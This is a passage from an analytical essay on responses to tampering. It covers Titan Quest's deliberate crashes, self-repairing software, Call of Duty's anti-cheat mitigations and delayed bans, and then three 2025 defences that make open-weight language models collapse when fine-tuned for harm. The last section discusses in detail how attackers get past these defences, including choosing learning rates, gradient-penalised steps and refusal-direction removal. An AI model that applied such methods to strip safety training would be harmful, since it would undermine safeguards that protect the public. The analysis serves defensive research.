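Crash logs would also help. A few weeks after the release, an Iron Lore developer quoted in Kalia's *Titan Quest Patch News @ TQ Vault* (2006) announced a logging system to identify the source of crashes that some players still had. FilePlanet's *Titan Quest Patch v1.01* shows that the game saved this log as a text file on the player's computer. Crackers could read the file too, so any entry that let support staff recognize a deliberate crash would have helped crackers do the same.

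### A crash that explains itself

GameWatcher's *THQ's Michael Fitch is fitched off at Iron Lore's untimely demise* (2008) reported that some forum readers argued that a message explaining why the game had stopped would have avoided the confusion. Gaming Nexus liked the idea but pointed out that pirates would then have looked for the message and removed the check, instead of thinking the game was crashing.

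After a silent crash, a cracker knows where the program stopped but not why. The cause could be a remaining check, an error in the crack or a bug that the original has too. A message reporting the tampering removes this doubt. It also helps the cracker locate the check, because they can search the program for the message's text, find the code that displays it and work back to the condition that triggered it.

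A designer can encrypt the message's text and display it much later, from an unrelated part of the program, so that it doesn't show where the check is, as with the fairy's warning in *Year of the Dragon*. But a cracker who sees the message during testing will still keep working on the crack, whereas one who sees an odd crash might dismiss it and publish.

For *Titan Quest*, a message would probably have done little harm. The crackers had published their copy without finding the crash at the cave, so most people who saw the message would have been pirates who had already downloaded that copy. The message might have led to a better crack sooner, but the pirates would have had less reason to call the game buggy.

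### Five hundred buyers with an unexplained fault

A very low rate of false positives can still affect many people. Suppose that a game has 500,000 buyers and that its protection misfires for 0.1 percent of them. Then

500,000 × 0.001 = 500

people have paid for a game that fails for no reason they can discover. If another 2 percent of buyers, or 10,000 people, have crashes caused by ordinary bugs, about one affected buyer in 21 has a problem with the protection. Support staff can't tell which one, because the symptoms are the same.

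Complaints from pirates make the 500 buyers whose copies misfire even harder to identify. Fitch cites research that estimates the PC piracy rate in the United States at 70 to 85 percent. At 80 percent, this game would have two million pirated copies. If a tenth of those contain a faulty crack and 1 percent of the people playing them complain, the support desk will receive 2,000 complaints from pirates. Even if all 500 buyers complain too, pirates will outnumber them four to one. A support desk that treats everyone who reports this crash as a pirate will therefore misjudge all 500 buyers, even though it will be right 80 percent of the time.

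The studio is also unlikely to find the fault before release. If only one computer in a thousand triggers it, a studio that tests 100 different computers has about a 10 percent chance of seeing it. By the formula used earlier for the Android apps, the studio would need to test 2,995 computers for a 95 percent chance. Fitch complained that PC hardware comes in more combinations than anyone could test.

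Iron Lore eventually removed the protection from *Titan Quest* in a patch and released the expansion, *Immortal Throne*, without any. Chieffo said the studio did this because copy protection frustrated customers without being very effective. The expansion leaked a week before it reached shops, which he said hurt sales.

### Repairing the program instead

*Tamper-Tolerant Software* (Jakubowski, Saw and Venkatesan, 2009) gives accidental triggering as one reason to avoid deliberate failures altogether. It notes that some bugs appear only in the protected version of a program, and that customers may find random failures hard to report. It proposes tamper-tolerant software instead, which corrects the effects of tampering and keeps running.

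The method divides a program into blocks and makes several copies of each. It rewrites the copies so that they contain different instructions but give the same results, much as Dodd varied his checksum code. The paper describes three ways to use them:

- With voting, the program runs every copy and accepts the most common result. If a cracker alters one of three copies of a licence check so that it always approves, the other two still refuse and the program refuses.
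- With detection and correction, the program checks each block for changes. If it finds one, it runs another copy or overwrites the altered code with a fresh one. It may first have to return to a saved earlier state, to undo whatever the altered code did.
- With random execution, the program picks a copy at random each time. If the cracker has altered one of three, the program behaves correctly two times in three. This isn't enough by itself, but the program can combine it with a return to a saved state, and will probably pick an unaltered copy on the next try.

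Attackers can also target the code that counts the votes or makes the repair. Jakubowski and colleagues suggest applying the method again to the protected program, so that the repair code has copies too.

Repair makes a false positive much less harmful. If a check misfires on an unaltered program, the program replaces correct code with equivalent code, and the 500 buyers might notice only a brief slowdown. But repair doesn't help when a drive misreads an original disc. The game still won't run, though it can show an ordinary request for the disc instead of crashing in a cave. A pirate whose crack the repair had undone would see the same request and would be unlikely to mistake it for a bug.

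The copies add a lot of overhead. Jakubowski and colleagues built only the random version and measured it on five standard test programs, including a chess program and a file compressor.

| Share of blocks copied | Redundant copies of each | Size of program | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2 | 1.2 to 1.9 times | 2.0 to 2.8 times |
| 100% | 2 | 1.7 to 4.3 times | 4.0 to 8.3 times |
| 100% | 16 | 6.5 to 27.5 times | 10.1 to 25.7 times |

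Part of the slowdown came from unoptimized code for choosing between copies, and a designer would normally protect only the sensitive parts of a program, along with a few others as camouflage. Even so, running at half speed would be a serious problem for a game. A separate test measured how much programs slowed when they repaired themselves by returning to a saved state. Functions went back at random, as if they had detected tampering, but the test involved no altered code. When each attempt had a 50 percent chance of going back, the programs took 1.3 to 2.7 times as long. The mechanism couldn't yet restore data shared by the whole program.

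Repair removes the crash that a debugger would stop at, but it still gives the attacker information. If the repair comes late, the altered program behaves as the attacker wanted for a while and then returns to normal. Jakubowski and colleagues concede that the length of this interval helps the attacker tell whether the altered code contained a check, just as the time before a delayed crash would. They therefore reuse the graph game of Dedić and colleagues almost unchanged, replacing the delayed crash with a delayed repair. If the program overwrites the altered code, the attacker can also find the repair code by setting a debugger to halt when anything writes to that address.

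They also give a simpler estimate of the attacker's work. Finding all n checks in a program takes time dn/p, where p is the probability that each check runs and d is the time each trial takes. With 100 checks, a probability of 1 percent and one-minute trials, this comes to 10,000 minutes, or about a week. The estimate applies to an attacker who tests one place at a time. An attacker who can provoke all the checks at once, and identify and remove whichever one fires, needs only about 570 trials, or nine and a half hours.

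## Call of Duty and responses chosen by the game's operator

Iron Lore had to build the responses in *Titan Quest* into the game before its release, and could remove them later only with a patch. The operator of an online game can choose a response long after release and switch to another the next day, because matches run through its server. Each player's copy of the game, called the client, sends that player's movements and shots to the server, which works out what happened and sends the result to everyone in the match. The server can therefore also monitor each player for signs of cheating.

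The attacker is usually a cheat developer, who sells software that aims automatically (an aimbot) or shows opponents through walls (a wallhack). Customers want a cheat that the operator can't detect, so the developer needs to know what gives it away. The game client runs on machines that the operator doesn't control. Activision's *RICOCHET* (2023), a progress report on the Ricochet anti-cheat system for the *Call of Duty* shooters, compares distributing the client to handing out copies of the company's house keys. The system launched in 2021 and combines checks on the server with a driver that, on PCs, runs at the deepest level of the player's operating system.

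### Keeping a cheater in the match

Activision calls Ricochet's responses during a match mitigations. In early 2022, it announced in a *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat Progress Report* that one of these, Damage Shield, had left testing. When the server detects tampering, Damage Shield stops the cheater from doing critical damage to other players. Players who are shot still lose a little health, so they notice the shots and can tell where they come from. Cloaking, which The Verge reported in April 2022, makes honest players invisible and inaudible to the cheater, although they can still see the cheater. Disarm, announced in the June 2022 *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat Progress Report*, takes away the cheater's weapons, including their fists.

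Activision says it delays removing cheaters so that it can study them. According to its *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat Progress Report* (2023), data from players under mitigation helps the company detect others who use similar software. It then removes the cheater from the match, bans the account, or does both. Degraded play limits the harm cheaters do while Activision collects this information. In *Operation Flashpoint*, degraded play was meant to hide a check or sell the game.

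The same report, from June 2023, introduced Hallucinations, false opponents that only cheaters can perceive. A Hallucination can distract a known cheater by copying a real player's movements. The server can also place one near a suspected cheater, who gives themselves away by reacting to it.

In *Reversing Anti-Cheat's Detection-Generation Cycle With Configurable Hallucinations*, Durst and Taylor (2023) explain why this might favour the defender. Normally the operator has to recognize inhuman play, such as a perfect half-turn onto an enemy's head, and the cheat developer only has to add a few mistakes to the aimbot. With Hallucinations, the cheat developer has to recognize the fakes, and the operator can change how the fakes behave.

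The server works out the true state of the match, then prepares a snapshot, roughly a list of the players and their positions, to send to the clients. The Hallucinations code copies a real player's entry into an empty place on this list and alters the copy, for instance to put the false player behind the suspect. The true state is already settled by then, so the false player can't interfere with the match. The client receives the false entry along with the real ones, so a cheat developer can't find it by watching the client create it. Durst and Taylor tested three popular cheat programs, which treated the false players as real in every available test.

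They still expected cheat developers to learn to recognize the simpler fakes, as had happened with two *Counter-Strike* add-ons more than a decade earlier. Their case depends on the assumption that imitating human movement is easier than detecting the imitation. They based that assumption on their experience of doing both and didn't measure it.

Activision also withdrew a mitigation called Quicksand in June 2023. Quicksand slowed or froze cheaters by changing their connection delay, and sometimes rearranged their controls so that the key for moving forward moved them backwards. It worked well in testing, but an enemy moving very slowly could distract honest players. Croteam had also reversed pirates' controls, but could have withdrawn that response only by getting players to install a new version of the game. In November 2023, Activision added Splat, which disables a cheater's parachute or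 makes the fall from a small hop fatal.

### What a mitigation gives away

Some of Activision's descriptions of its mitigations are hard to reconcile with its claim that they keep cheaters "in the dark". It writes that someone hit by Damage Shield eventually realizes the system has detected them, and that Splat is immediately obvious. A cheat developer could test for Damage Shield by shooting at a friend's character. If a kill that normally takes five hits now takes thirty, the server has detected the cheat. The developer can then change the cheat and repeat the test, learning the result almost as quickly as a cracker does from an instant crash.

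The verdict doesn't reveal what the server noticed, though. Hallucinations used in secret reveal even less, because the game doesn't have to respond right away when a suspect reacts to one.

### Bans that arrive late and together

Other operators delay bans to hide what they have detected. According to an older version of Valve's documentation for game developers, Valve Anti-Cheat (VAC) marked an account when it detected a cheat but enforced the ban a few days later, partly to make it hard for the cheating community to know whether VAC was detecting a particular cheat. Valve also refuses to tell banned players which program it found. It explains in *I've been VAC banned* that sharing this information would only help cheat developers.

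Riot Games' *Vanguard x VALORANT*, about the anti-cheat system for the shooter *VALORANT*, explains in more detail why Riot delays bans. If Riot banned cheaters at once, a cheat developer could change the cheat, test it on a new account, and repeat until the bans stopped. The delay slows this cycle and keeps each detection method useful for longer.

Suppose a developer makes ten changes to a cheat over three weeks, and the operator starts detecting it after the fourth. If the operator bans immediately, customers lose their accounts soon after that update, and the developer knows which change to undo. If the operator waits and bans everyone at the end of the three weeks, customers who installed every update lose their accounts together, and the developer can't tell which change the operator noticed or when.

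A developer can recover some of this information by running each version on a separate account. When the bans arrive, the accounts with the first three versions survive and the other seven are banned, so the fourth change was probably the one detected. But the developer has still waited up to three weeks for an answer that might have taken an hour.

The operator can make even this result less reliable by leaving some detected accounts for a later batch. If each detected account has an even chance of being left, the developer needs five accounts per version, or fifty in all, to have at least a 95 percent chance that a detected version loses one or more accounts in the current batch. No operator mentioned here says that it does exactly this, but Riot Games' */dev* article on bringing its system to *League of Legends* says that seemingly arbitrary bans help hide its methods.

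In February 2023, Valve banned more than 40,000 *Dota 2* accounts in one day for cheating over the previous few weeks. *Valve bans over 40,000 Dota 2 cheaters* (Inquirer Esports, 2023) reports that Valve had planted data that the game never reads in normal play, so any account that read it was running a cheat. The bans exposed this trap only after it had identified the accounts. *Valve uses "honeypot" to catch and permanently ban 40,000 cheaters in Dota* (Kerr, 2023) reports that Valve had also fixed the flaw behind these cheats.

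Bans can also come in batches without a deliberate delay. Blizzard, another publisher, attributes its periodic large ban waves to the extra effort needed to analyse well-hidden cheats. Once it has a new way to detect them, it applies that method to tens of thousands of accounts.

### The price for honest players

Riot Games admits that some players suffer while it delays banning cheaters. Its */dev* retrospective on *League of Legends* reports that cheaters used to play more than 45 games before a ban and now play fewer than ten, and that most of the remaining delay is deliberate. A standard match has ten players, so a cheater spoils each game for nine others. Counting people again each time they meet the cheater, that is about 405 players over 45 games and 90 over ten.

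Cheaters left in play may also lead others to cheat. The independent study *Cheating in online gaming spreads through observation and victimization* (2020), which used data from a game run by Kakao Games, found that players take up cheating after seeing it or suffering from it. The study identified cheaters by the company's bans, so it missed any whom the company hadn't caught. An earlier study of Valve's network, *Cheaters in the Steam Community Gaming Social Network* (2011), found that players with more cheaters among their friends were more likely to become cheaters later. Neither result shows how much cheating a week's delay adds, but a delay that protects a detection method could still increase the number of cheaters to catch.

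A mitigation protects honest players during the wait before a ban, but it may also alert the cheater. Valve has gone further in *Counter-Strike 2*, where its VAC Live system cancels the match when it detects a cheater, according to *Valve Anti-Cheat* on the user-edited Valve Developer Community. The passage about delayed bans is missing from a March 2026 copy of Valve's *Anti-Cheat Integration*. However, that page now covers bans requested by game developers, so the missing passage doesn't show that Valve has stopped delaying its own bans.

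### Mistaken bans

Activision insists that mitigations can't fire by accident and that neither playing well nor a flood of reports from other players can trigger them. A faulty detection still could, and Activision's detections have been wrong. In October 2024 it admitted that someone had found a way to make Ricochet ban innocent players, and said it had restored a small number of accounts. PC Gamer's *Activision says it fixed a workaround in Call of Duty anti-cheat* reports a cheat maker's claim that they could get anyone banned by typing two words into the chat. That would be possible if a check searched the game's memory for text found in cheats, because chat messages are also stored there. During an early test of *Black Ops 6*, thousands of players reported mistaken bans, according to Dot Esports' *Not even CoD pros are safe from Ricochet*.

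Valve has made similar mistakes. Its developer wiki describes more than 12,000 wrongful bans in an older *Call of Duty* game, issued after Steam updated a file the game had already loaded. Valve lifted the bans and gave each affected player two copies of another game, one to keep and one to give away. PCGamesN's *Sizable VAC ban wave hits supposedly innocent CS2 players* (2026) reported that Valve reversed another set of wrongful bans, in *Counter-Strike 2*, in January 2026.

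These players were better off than a *Titan Quest* buyer whose protection misfired, because they knew the operator had banned them, and the operator could use its records to find and restore the affected accounts. But a mistaken ban is hard to contest when the operator keeps its detection methods secret. Valve accepts no appeals against VAC bans and won't reveal what it detected, so an innocent player has to wait for Valve to find the error. A wrongly applied mitigation might be worse, because a player whose shots do little damage could easily blame the connection.

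### Ban counts and percentages

In 2022 Activision reported that complaints about cheaters fell while mitigations were active, and that it had banned more than 180,000 further accounts. It conceded that the bans could also have contributed to the fall. A year later, it said that it had mitigated four players in *Modern Warfare II* for every player report. This ratio is weak evidence of how well mitigations work, because a report doesn't prove that anyone cheated, and Activision described a rise in false reports in the same post.

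By 2025, Activision was putting more emphasis on speed. Windows Central's *Activision's Team RICOCHET shares more anti-cheat data from Black Ops 7's beta* (2025) reports the company's claims that 99 percent of matches were free of cheaters by the end of the *Black Ops 7* beta, and that it took no more than three matches to remove the cheaters who got in. According to Insider Gaming, Activision also claimed to have stopped 97 percent of detected cheaters within 30 minutes, a figure that excludes cheaters Ricochet never detected. PC Gamer's *Activision anti-cheat team goes on another victory lap* (2025) fairly criticized the company for not explaining how it reached its estimates.

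Mitigations remain part of Ricochet, but they are less prominent than they were in 2022 and 2023. Activision still listed them in its general description of the system in June 2026, and the guide *Call of Duty RICOCHET Anti-Cheat Explained* names Cloaking, Disarm and Damage Shield as current in *Black Ops 7*.

None of these figures compares immediate with delayed bans. An operator could randomly assign detected accounts to one or the other, but cheat developers would learn from the immediate bans and spoil the comparison. To avoid this, the operator would have to use different detection methods for the two groups, or separate regions with separate cheats. A holiday break at Riot Games came closer to an experiment, though on a different question. *Vanguard hits new bans per second record* reports that cheaters multiplied while the company couldn't release updates. This supports the view that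 detection methods quickly stop working, but doesn't show how much longer they last when bans are delayed.

### What stays on the server

A cracker with an offline game has the whole program, including the code that responds to tampering. In *Call of Duty*, the code that decides whether to apply Damage Shield stays on Activision's server. Someone tracing the weakened shots back through the client would reach a message from the server and could go no further.

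Replaying a recording of the client would reproduce the server's message but not show why the server sent it. Repeating the same actions in a new match might bring a different response if the operator has changed the rules.

The attacker also can't undo a failed attempt by restoring a saved copy. Reinstalling the client leaves the ban in place, and the server keeps its record of the attempt. The attacker needs another account, which may not cost much, since *Warzone* is free and thieves trade in stolen accounts. Activision found more than 110,000 accounts exposed in this way in 2023 and returned them to their owners. It can also permanently suspend players for hiding their hardware's identity, which makes starting again harder.

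Even an immediate response can be hard to remove if the check runs on a server the attacker can't modify. Activision's *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat Update* (2026) announced in February that PCs would have to pass a check by a Microsoft cloud service before a ranked match. The service examines evidence of whether the PC is in a trusted state and blocks the PC if someone has tampered with it. The attacker learns at once that the check failed and where, but can't change the code on Microsoft's server and has to forge the evidence instead. A company that fine-tunes language models for customers on its own servers has similar control. The publisher of an open-weight model gives up that control by releasing the weights.

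## SEAM, CTRAP and SDD: language models that fail when fine-tuned for harm

Once a publisher has released a model's weights, any response to harmful fine-tuning has to be built into those weights. The usual safeguard, training the model to refuse harmful requests, is cheap to remove. *Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) cites an earlier experiment in which fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on just ten harmful examples undid its refusals for less than 20 cents.

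Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues proposed a stronger protection, which they called task blocking, in *Self-Destructing Models* (2022). The developer trains a model to stay useful for wanted tasks but be hard to adapt to harmful ones. They hoped an attacker would then need more data, computing power and expertise. The paper's August 2023 revision named restricted access and export controls as the main methods then in use against such misuse, but neither works once anyone can download the weights.

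Their method looks for weights that are a local optimum for the harmful task, a point from which small changes bring no improvement, so fine-tuning gets stuck. Wang and colleagues object that an attacker can still get past this point with a high learning rate or a lot of harmful data. Despite the name, a blocked model can keep its other abilities while failing to learn the harmful task. Three designs published in 2025 try to make harmful fine-tuning ruin those abilities, so that the model can't answer any question well, including harmful ones.

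### Why unlearning wasn't enough

In *CTRAP*, Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025) first tested two defences based on unlearning, which tries to remove harmful knowledge from a model. They applied each defence to Llama2-7B, a Meta model with about seven billion weights, and then fine-tuned each defended model on 500 harmful examples. At first, these models learned the harmful answers more slowly than an undefended copy. But after about 400 steps their training loss was as low as the undefended copy's, and their answers eventually became about as harmful.

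Yi and colleagues argue that a model that can still read, reason and write can use the attacker's examples to relearn whatever the defender removed. They conclude that a defence should take away this general ability to learn, but only when someone trains the model for harm.

### SEAM and its opposing gradients

Fine-tuning an undefended model on harmful examples does little damage to its other abilities. SEAM, a defence by Wang and colleagues, trains the model so that the fine-tuning gradients from harmful and ordinary examples point in roughly opposite directions. Each step that makes the model better at harmful answers then makes it worse at everything else.

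Take a model with only two weights. Suppose the harmful gradient is (1, 0) and the benign gradient is (−0.8, 0.6), both of length one. Fine-tuning moves the weights against the gradient, so a harmful step of 0.1 changes them by (−0.1, 0). For a small step, the change in a loss is roughly the gradient multiplied by the change in the weights, which gives

change in harmful loss ≈ 1 × (−0.1) + 0 × 0 = −0.1

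change in benign loss ≈ (−0.8) × (−0.1) + 0.6 × 0 = +0.08

The model has gotten better at harmful answers and worse at ordinary ones by almost as much. If the benign gradient had been (0.8, 0.6), the same step would have lowered the benign loss by 0.08 instead.

SEAM measures the angle between the gradients by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are exactly opposed. In the example it is −0.8. The developer trains the model to minimize

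L = L_ul + αL_up + βL_sd

where α and β set the weight of each term (1 and 0.01 in most of the tests).

- L_sd, the self-destructive loss, is the cosine similarity itself. Lowering it turns the gradients away from each other.
- L_ul, the unlearning loss, is the negative of the loss on harmful examples. Lowering it makes the model worse at harmful answers, so an attacker needs more steps to get them back, and each extra step does more damage.
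- L_up, the utility preservation loss, is the loss on the same harmful requests paired with refusals, which another model wrote. It keeps the model refusing, and it also stops the unlearning from ruining the model before release.

Lowering L_sd depends on how the gradients change as the weights change. For seven billion weights, the full table of these second derivatives would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, so Wang and colleagues estimate their effect by moving the weights very slightly, computing the gradients again and taking the difference. Even so, including L_sd made training take about three times as long.

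In tests without L_sd, harmful fine-tuning barely affected the model's general ability. With L_sd included but β reduced to 0.0001, one of the stronger attacks produced a model that was both harmful and capable. The collapse therefore seems to come from the opposing gradients.

### SEAM under attack

Wang and colleagues assumed that the attacker holds the weights and can choose the learning rate and other settings. They used a classifier to rate the harmfulness of each model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 100. They measured general ability by averaging the model's results on four standard benchmarks, including MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects.

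The defence had little effect on Llama2-7B before any attack. The model's average benchmark score was 51.6 without the defence and 50.8 with it, and its harmfulness score was 5.0 in both cases. Both versions were then fine-tuned on 1,000 harmful examples for 250 steps, at five learning rates. The table gives averages over 20 trials.

| Learning rate | Harmfulness, undefended | Harmfulness, SEAM | Ability, undefended | Ability, SEAM |
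|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 47.3 | 2.6 | 51.7 | 47.9 |
| 0.00005 | 77.5 | 3.1 | 50.6 | 42.7 |
| 0.00008 | 80.4 | 5.5 | 49.7 | 39.3 |
| 0.0001 | 78.8 | 0.2 | 49.8 | 25.8 |
| 0.0002 | 79.5 | 0.0 | 50.2 | 26.6 |

The undefended model became harmful and stayed capable. The SEAM model's benchmark score fell slightly under the weakest attack and by nearly half under the two strongest. Random guessing on four-option questions would score 25, so a model that scores 26.6 has lost almost all the ability that the benchmarks measure.

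One of the sample questions asks how to crack a game. After the attack at a learning rate of 0.00005, the SEAM model still refused in fluent English and recommended buying the game. At 0.0001, it produced a meaningless string of short words and punctuation marks.

Between these two settings, the attacker gets a model that has lost some ability but still refuses. Wang and colleagues call this a dilemma, because a weak attack leaves the refusals in place and a strong one ruins the model. That is true only if no setting in between produces a harmful model that still works.

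### Attacks that met the threshold

Wang and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the model's harmfulness ended above 10 and its ability above 30. They report that no attack in their main series met both conditions.

In another test, Wang and colleagues trained SEAM on seven categories of harmful content and attacked it with seven others. The weakest attack, which used the lowest of five learning rates, gave a harmfulness of 11.7 and an ability of 49.7, which meets both conditions. They nevertheless conclude that SEAM remains effective in unseen domains. SEAM did help, since the same attack gave a harmfulness of 27.1 on the undefended model, and at the four higher learning rates SEAM's harmfulness stayed below 2. But an attacker can try all five learning rates and keep the best result.

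This matters for a released model because nobody can list every kind of harm in advance, so an attacker may well want something the defender's examples didn't cover.

Two attacks on newer Llama models also met the threshold. A three-billion-parameter model ended with a harmfulness of 17.5, and its ability fell from 51.0 to 40.4. An eight-billion-parameter model ended with a harmfulness of 12.6, and its ability fell from 55.2 to 35.5. The first model's ability was still well above guessing.

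Several gentler attacks came close:

| Attack on Llama2-7B | Harmfulness | Ability |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent harmful examples mixed with ordinary ones | 9.5 | 50.8 |
| Harmful examples, with a penalty for losing ordinary ability | 9.4 | 44.6 |
| Learning rate of 0.000005 for 2,500 steps | 9.7 | 40.5 |
| Learning rate of 0.000001 for 12,500 steps | 9.9 | 39.2 |

A threshold of 9 would have counted all four as successes. In the first two, harmfulness was still rising slowly as the attacks intensified, and Wang and colleagues tried nothing stronger. They describe the mixed attack as causing a graceful loss of ability, but the model had scored 50.9 before it, so it lost almost none. SEAM resisted this attack rather well without collapsing, given that the undefended model reached a harmfulness score of 76.6.

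The two-weight example suggests why a penalty might help the attacker. They could change the weights by (−0.06, −0.08), also a step of 0.1, instead of following the harmful gradient exactly. The harmful loss then falls by 0.06, and the benign loss changes by 0.048 − 0.048 = 0. The attacker makes 60 percent of the progress that the exact gradient would give and, to a first approximation, does no damage. Only exactly opposed gradients would rule out such a step. A real attacker would need ordinary data to estimate the benign gradient, but such data is easy to find. The penalty that Wang and colleagues tested is a milder form of the same idea, and they leave it to future work to study attacks designed to preserve the model's abilities.

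It is less clear how harmful these models really were, because the classifier tends to react to words of agreement such as "yes" or "sure" and can overrate an empty answer. It gave a harmfulness score of 52.5 to a model from Alibaba's Qwen family whose ability had fallen to 25.7. Wang and colleagues say that answers with high scores become uninformative after a collapse, and GPT-4o, which they used as a second judge, gave SEAM scores of 2 or less. But those scores are for the main attacks on Llama2-7B, and they report none for the Qwen model or for the attacks that met the threshold.

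The attacker can also avoid fine-tuning. Other researchers had found that refusal depends largely on one direction in a model's internal activity, which an attacker can remove by editing the weights. This attack succeeded 98 percent of the time against SEAM and 99 percent against the undefended model. It involves no training on harmful examples, so it never triggers the collapse. The crackers of *Year of the Dragon* similarly restored the original code before most of the checks ran. Wang and colleagues reduced the success rate to 36 percent with a separate defence, training the model on 500 more varied refusals.

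### CTRAP and its simulated step

CTRAP, short for collapse trap, controls the result of a harmful fine-tuning step, rather than its direction as SEAM does. During training, CTRAP calculates how one such step would change the model's weights and trains the model so that it would produce nonsense with the changed weights.

The nonsense is one fixed token repeated over and over, and Yi and colleagues chose "error". A token is a word or part of a word, and a language model writes by predicting one token after another. Their collapse loss is the average of −ln p over every position in some ordinary dialogue, where p is the probability the model gives "error" there. A low loss means that the model has collapsed. If p is 0.9 everywhere, the loss is about 0.1, and if p is 0.001, it is about 6.9.

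The developer minimizes

ℓ(θ; alignment data) + λ × ℓ_collapse(θ − α∇ℓ(θ; harmful data); general data)

where θ is the current weights, ℓ is the ordinary training loss and ∇ℓ its gradient. The first term trains the model to refuse harmful requests and answer ordinary ones. The second has three stages. The software computes the gradient on harmful examples, takes a simulated step of size α along it, and measures the collapse loss at the weights where that step would end. Minimizing both terms gives a model that behaves normally where it is but would start repeating "error" if someone moved it in a harmful direction.

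The simulation covers only one step, whereas a real attack may take a thousand. Yi and colleagues expect repeated harmful updates to make the damage worse. The size of the simulated step, α, also has to be neither too small nor too large. In a test with 100 harmful examples, 2.2 percent of answers were harmful when α was 0.1, compared with 12.2 percent when it was 0.01 and 10.5 percent when it was 1.

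### What CTRAP achieved

Yi and colleagues assumed a hosted service. The attacker uploads examples, the provider fine-tunes the model and runs it, and the attacker sends it requests. The attacker chooses only the data, because the provider sets the learning rate and the number of steps. SEAM's attacker had much more freedom, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable.

The scores below are the percentage of 1,000 test requests for which a classifier judged the request and answer together to be harmful.

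| Model | Undefended, 300 harmful examples | CTRAP, 300 | Undefended, 500 | CTRAP, 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 21.7 | 2.1 | 36.7 | 1.6 |
| Gemma2-9B | 43.8 | 2.5 | 65.5 | 11.3 |
| Llama2-7B | 36.4 | 2.7 | 52.6 | 30.7 |

CTRAP did better than every other defence in the comparison when the attacker's data was entirely harmful. But larger attacks were more effective on Llama2-7B, where the score rose from 2.7 with 300 examples to 12.8 with 400 and 30.7 with 500. A trap that gets stronger with harmful training should make larger attacks less effective. Yi and colleagues write that the mechanism aims to stop attackers regardless of how intense the attack is, and on this model it evidently didn't. They tested no more than 500 examples, so it isn't clear whether the score would have kept rising or the model would eventually have collapsed.

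Attackers may also hide harmful examples among ordinary ones. When 5 to 25 percent of the data was harmful, CTRAP kept the average score between 1.3 and 3.6 on all three models. An earlier defence called Booster did slightly better on Llama2-7B, with 3.1 against CTRAP's 3.6.

In the sample answers, the model apparently began sensibly before collapsing into repetition. Asked about the worst curse words in the United States, it wrote "There are no" and then repeated "error" until it ran out of space. Another answer got as far as the chemical name of a drug before the repetition began.

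Beyond such samples, there is little evidence of a general collapse. Unlike Wang and colleagues, Yi and colleagues didn't test the attacked models on a benchmark of general ability. They rely instead on a graph of the collapse loss, and their description of it seems to contradict their own definition. They write that the collapse loss rises sharply during harmful fine-tuning, when the trap is triggered, and stays low during benign fine-tuning. By their definition, it should do the opposite, because a model that repeats "error" has a low collapse loss and a normal model has a high one. They repeat the reversal in an appendix, where they write that CTRAP aims for a high collapse loss after the harmful step, although the formula minimizes it.

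They may have plotted something else under the same name, such as the model's loss on ordinary text, which would rise in a collapse. The repeated "error" in the samples fits the formula, so the mistake is probably in the description, not the method. Even so, the graph isn't independent evidence of a collapse until someone establishes what it shows.

### SDD and its answers to the wrong questions

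*SDD* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler method, self-degraded defence, which involves no gradients of gradients and no simulated attack. The developer fine-tunes the model on harmful requests paired with good answers to unrelated questions. Someone who asks how to kill a person might get clear instructions for making coffee.

Chen and colleagues collected about 8,000 such pairs, covering 14 categories of harm. They matched each request with a random answer from existing collections of good answers, then used another model to compare the meaning of the two. If the request and answer were too similar, they drew a different answer, since a request about explosives might otherwise be paired with a chemistry lesson.

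An attacker who then fine-tunes the model to give harmful answers also makes its original answers, such as the coffee instructions, less likely. An ordinary model's original answers to harmful requests are refusals, so it loses its refusals and little else. An SDD model answers them with well-written, useful text, and Chen and colleagues argue that training a model away from such text makes it lose its general ability to produce it.

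The argument has a gap, because a model could learn not to give coffee instructions to someone who asks about killing and still give them to someone who asks about coffee. Chen and colleagues offer a theorem, but it applies to a much simplified model and shows only that general ability falls under some conditions. Experiments have to establish whether a real language model meets those conditions.

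Chen and colleagues tested SDD on the chat version of Llama2-7B, assuming an attacker with full access to the weights. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, 80 percent of the undefended model's answers received the highest possible harm rating. With SDD, no answers received that rating before or after the attack. They point out that some of the answers may still have been harmful, because the figure counts only the worst rating. On the version of Llama2-7B without chat training, the rate was 18 percent with SDD and 43 percent without it.

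The effect on general ability was large:

| Chat version of Llama2-7B | MMLU | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 46.35 | 33.40 |
| SDD | 47.04 | 33.00 |
| SDD after benign fine-tuning | 49.14 | 35.00 |
| SDD after malicious fine-tuning | 29.33 | 13.80 |

OpenBookQA is a set of science questions. Chen and colleagues report a 36 percent fall on MMLU, but they measure it from the undefended model. The fall is about 38 percent when measured from the SDD model that the attacker started with.

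The table has no row for the undefended model after the same malicious fine-tuning, so we can't tell how much of the fall SDD caused. Some fine-tuning damages a model whether or not it has a defence. In the tests of SEAM, undefended models kept nearly all their ability, so SDD probably caused most of the fall here. But Chen and colleagues used different data and settings, and they could easily have tested the undefended model.

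### Fine-tuning for honest purposes

For these defences, a false positive is a collapse during harmless fine-tuning. The designers tested for this mainly by training the models on ordinary tasks, and found little sign of it. A SEAM model scored 94.4 percent on judging whether film reviews were positive and 17.3 percent on school mathematics problems, compared with 94.0 and 18.8 percent for an undefended model. On the same two tasks, CTRAP averaged 93.7 and 40.7 percent over three models, compared with 93.0 and 40.7 percent without the defence. An SDD model improved slightly after training on ordinary conversations, as the table above shows.

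These tasks are far from anything harmful, so they are an easy test. Wang and colleagues also tried a harder one, with 2,000 requests that sound dangerous but are harmless. Afterwards, the SEAM model's ability had risen from 50.8 to 52.4, and the share of safe requests it wrongly refused had fallen from 16 to 8 percent. It also did about as well as an undefended model after training on medical or legal questions.

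None of the three papers tested legitimate fine-tuning on harmful text. A company might fine-tune a model to recognize threats or sort reports of abuse, using examples that contain much of the same language as an attacker's. Those examples would pair the text with labels instead of harmful answers, so the gradients may differ enough to avoid a collapse. But a defence based on gradients could still fail to distinguish the company from an attacker, just as *Year of the Dragon* could not distinguish a cracker from a player who wanted different music.

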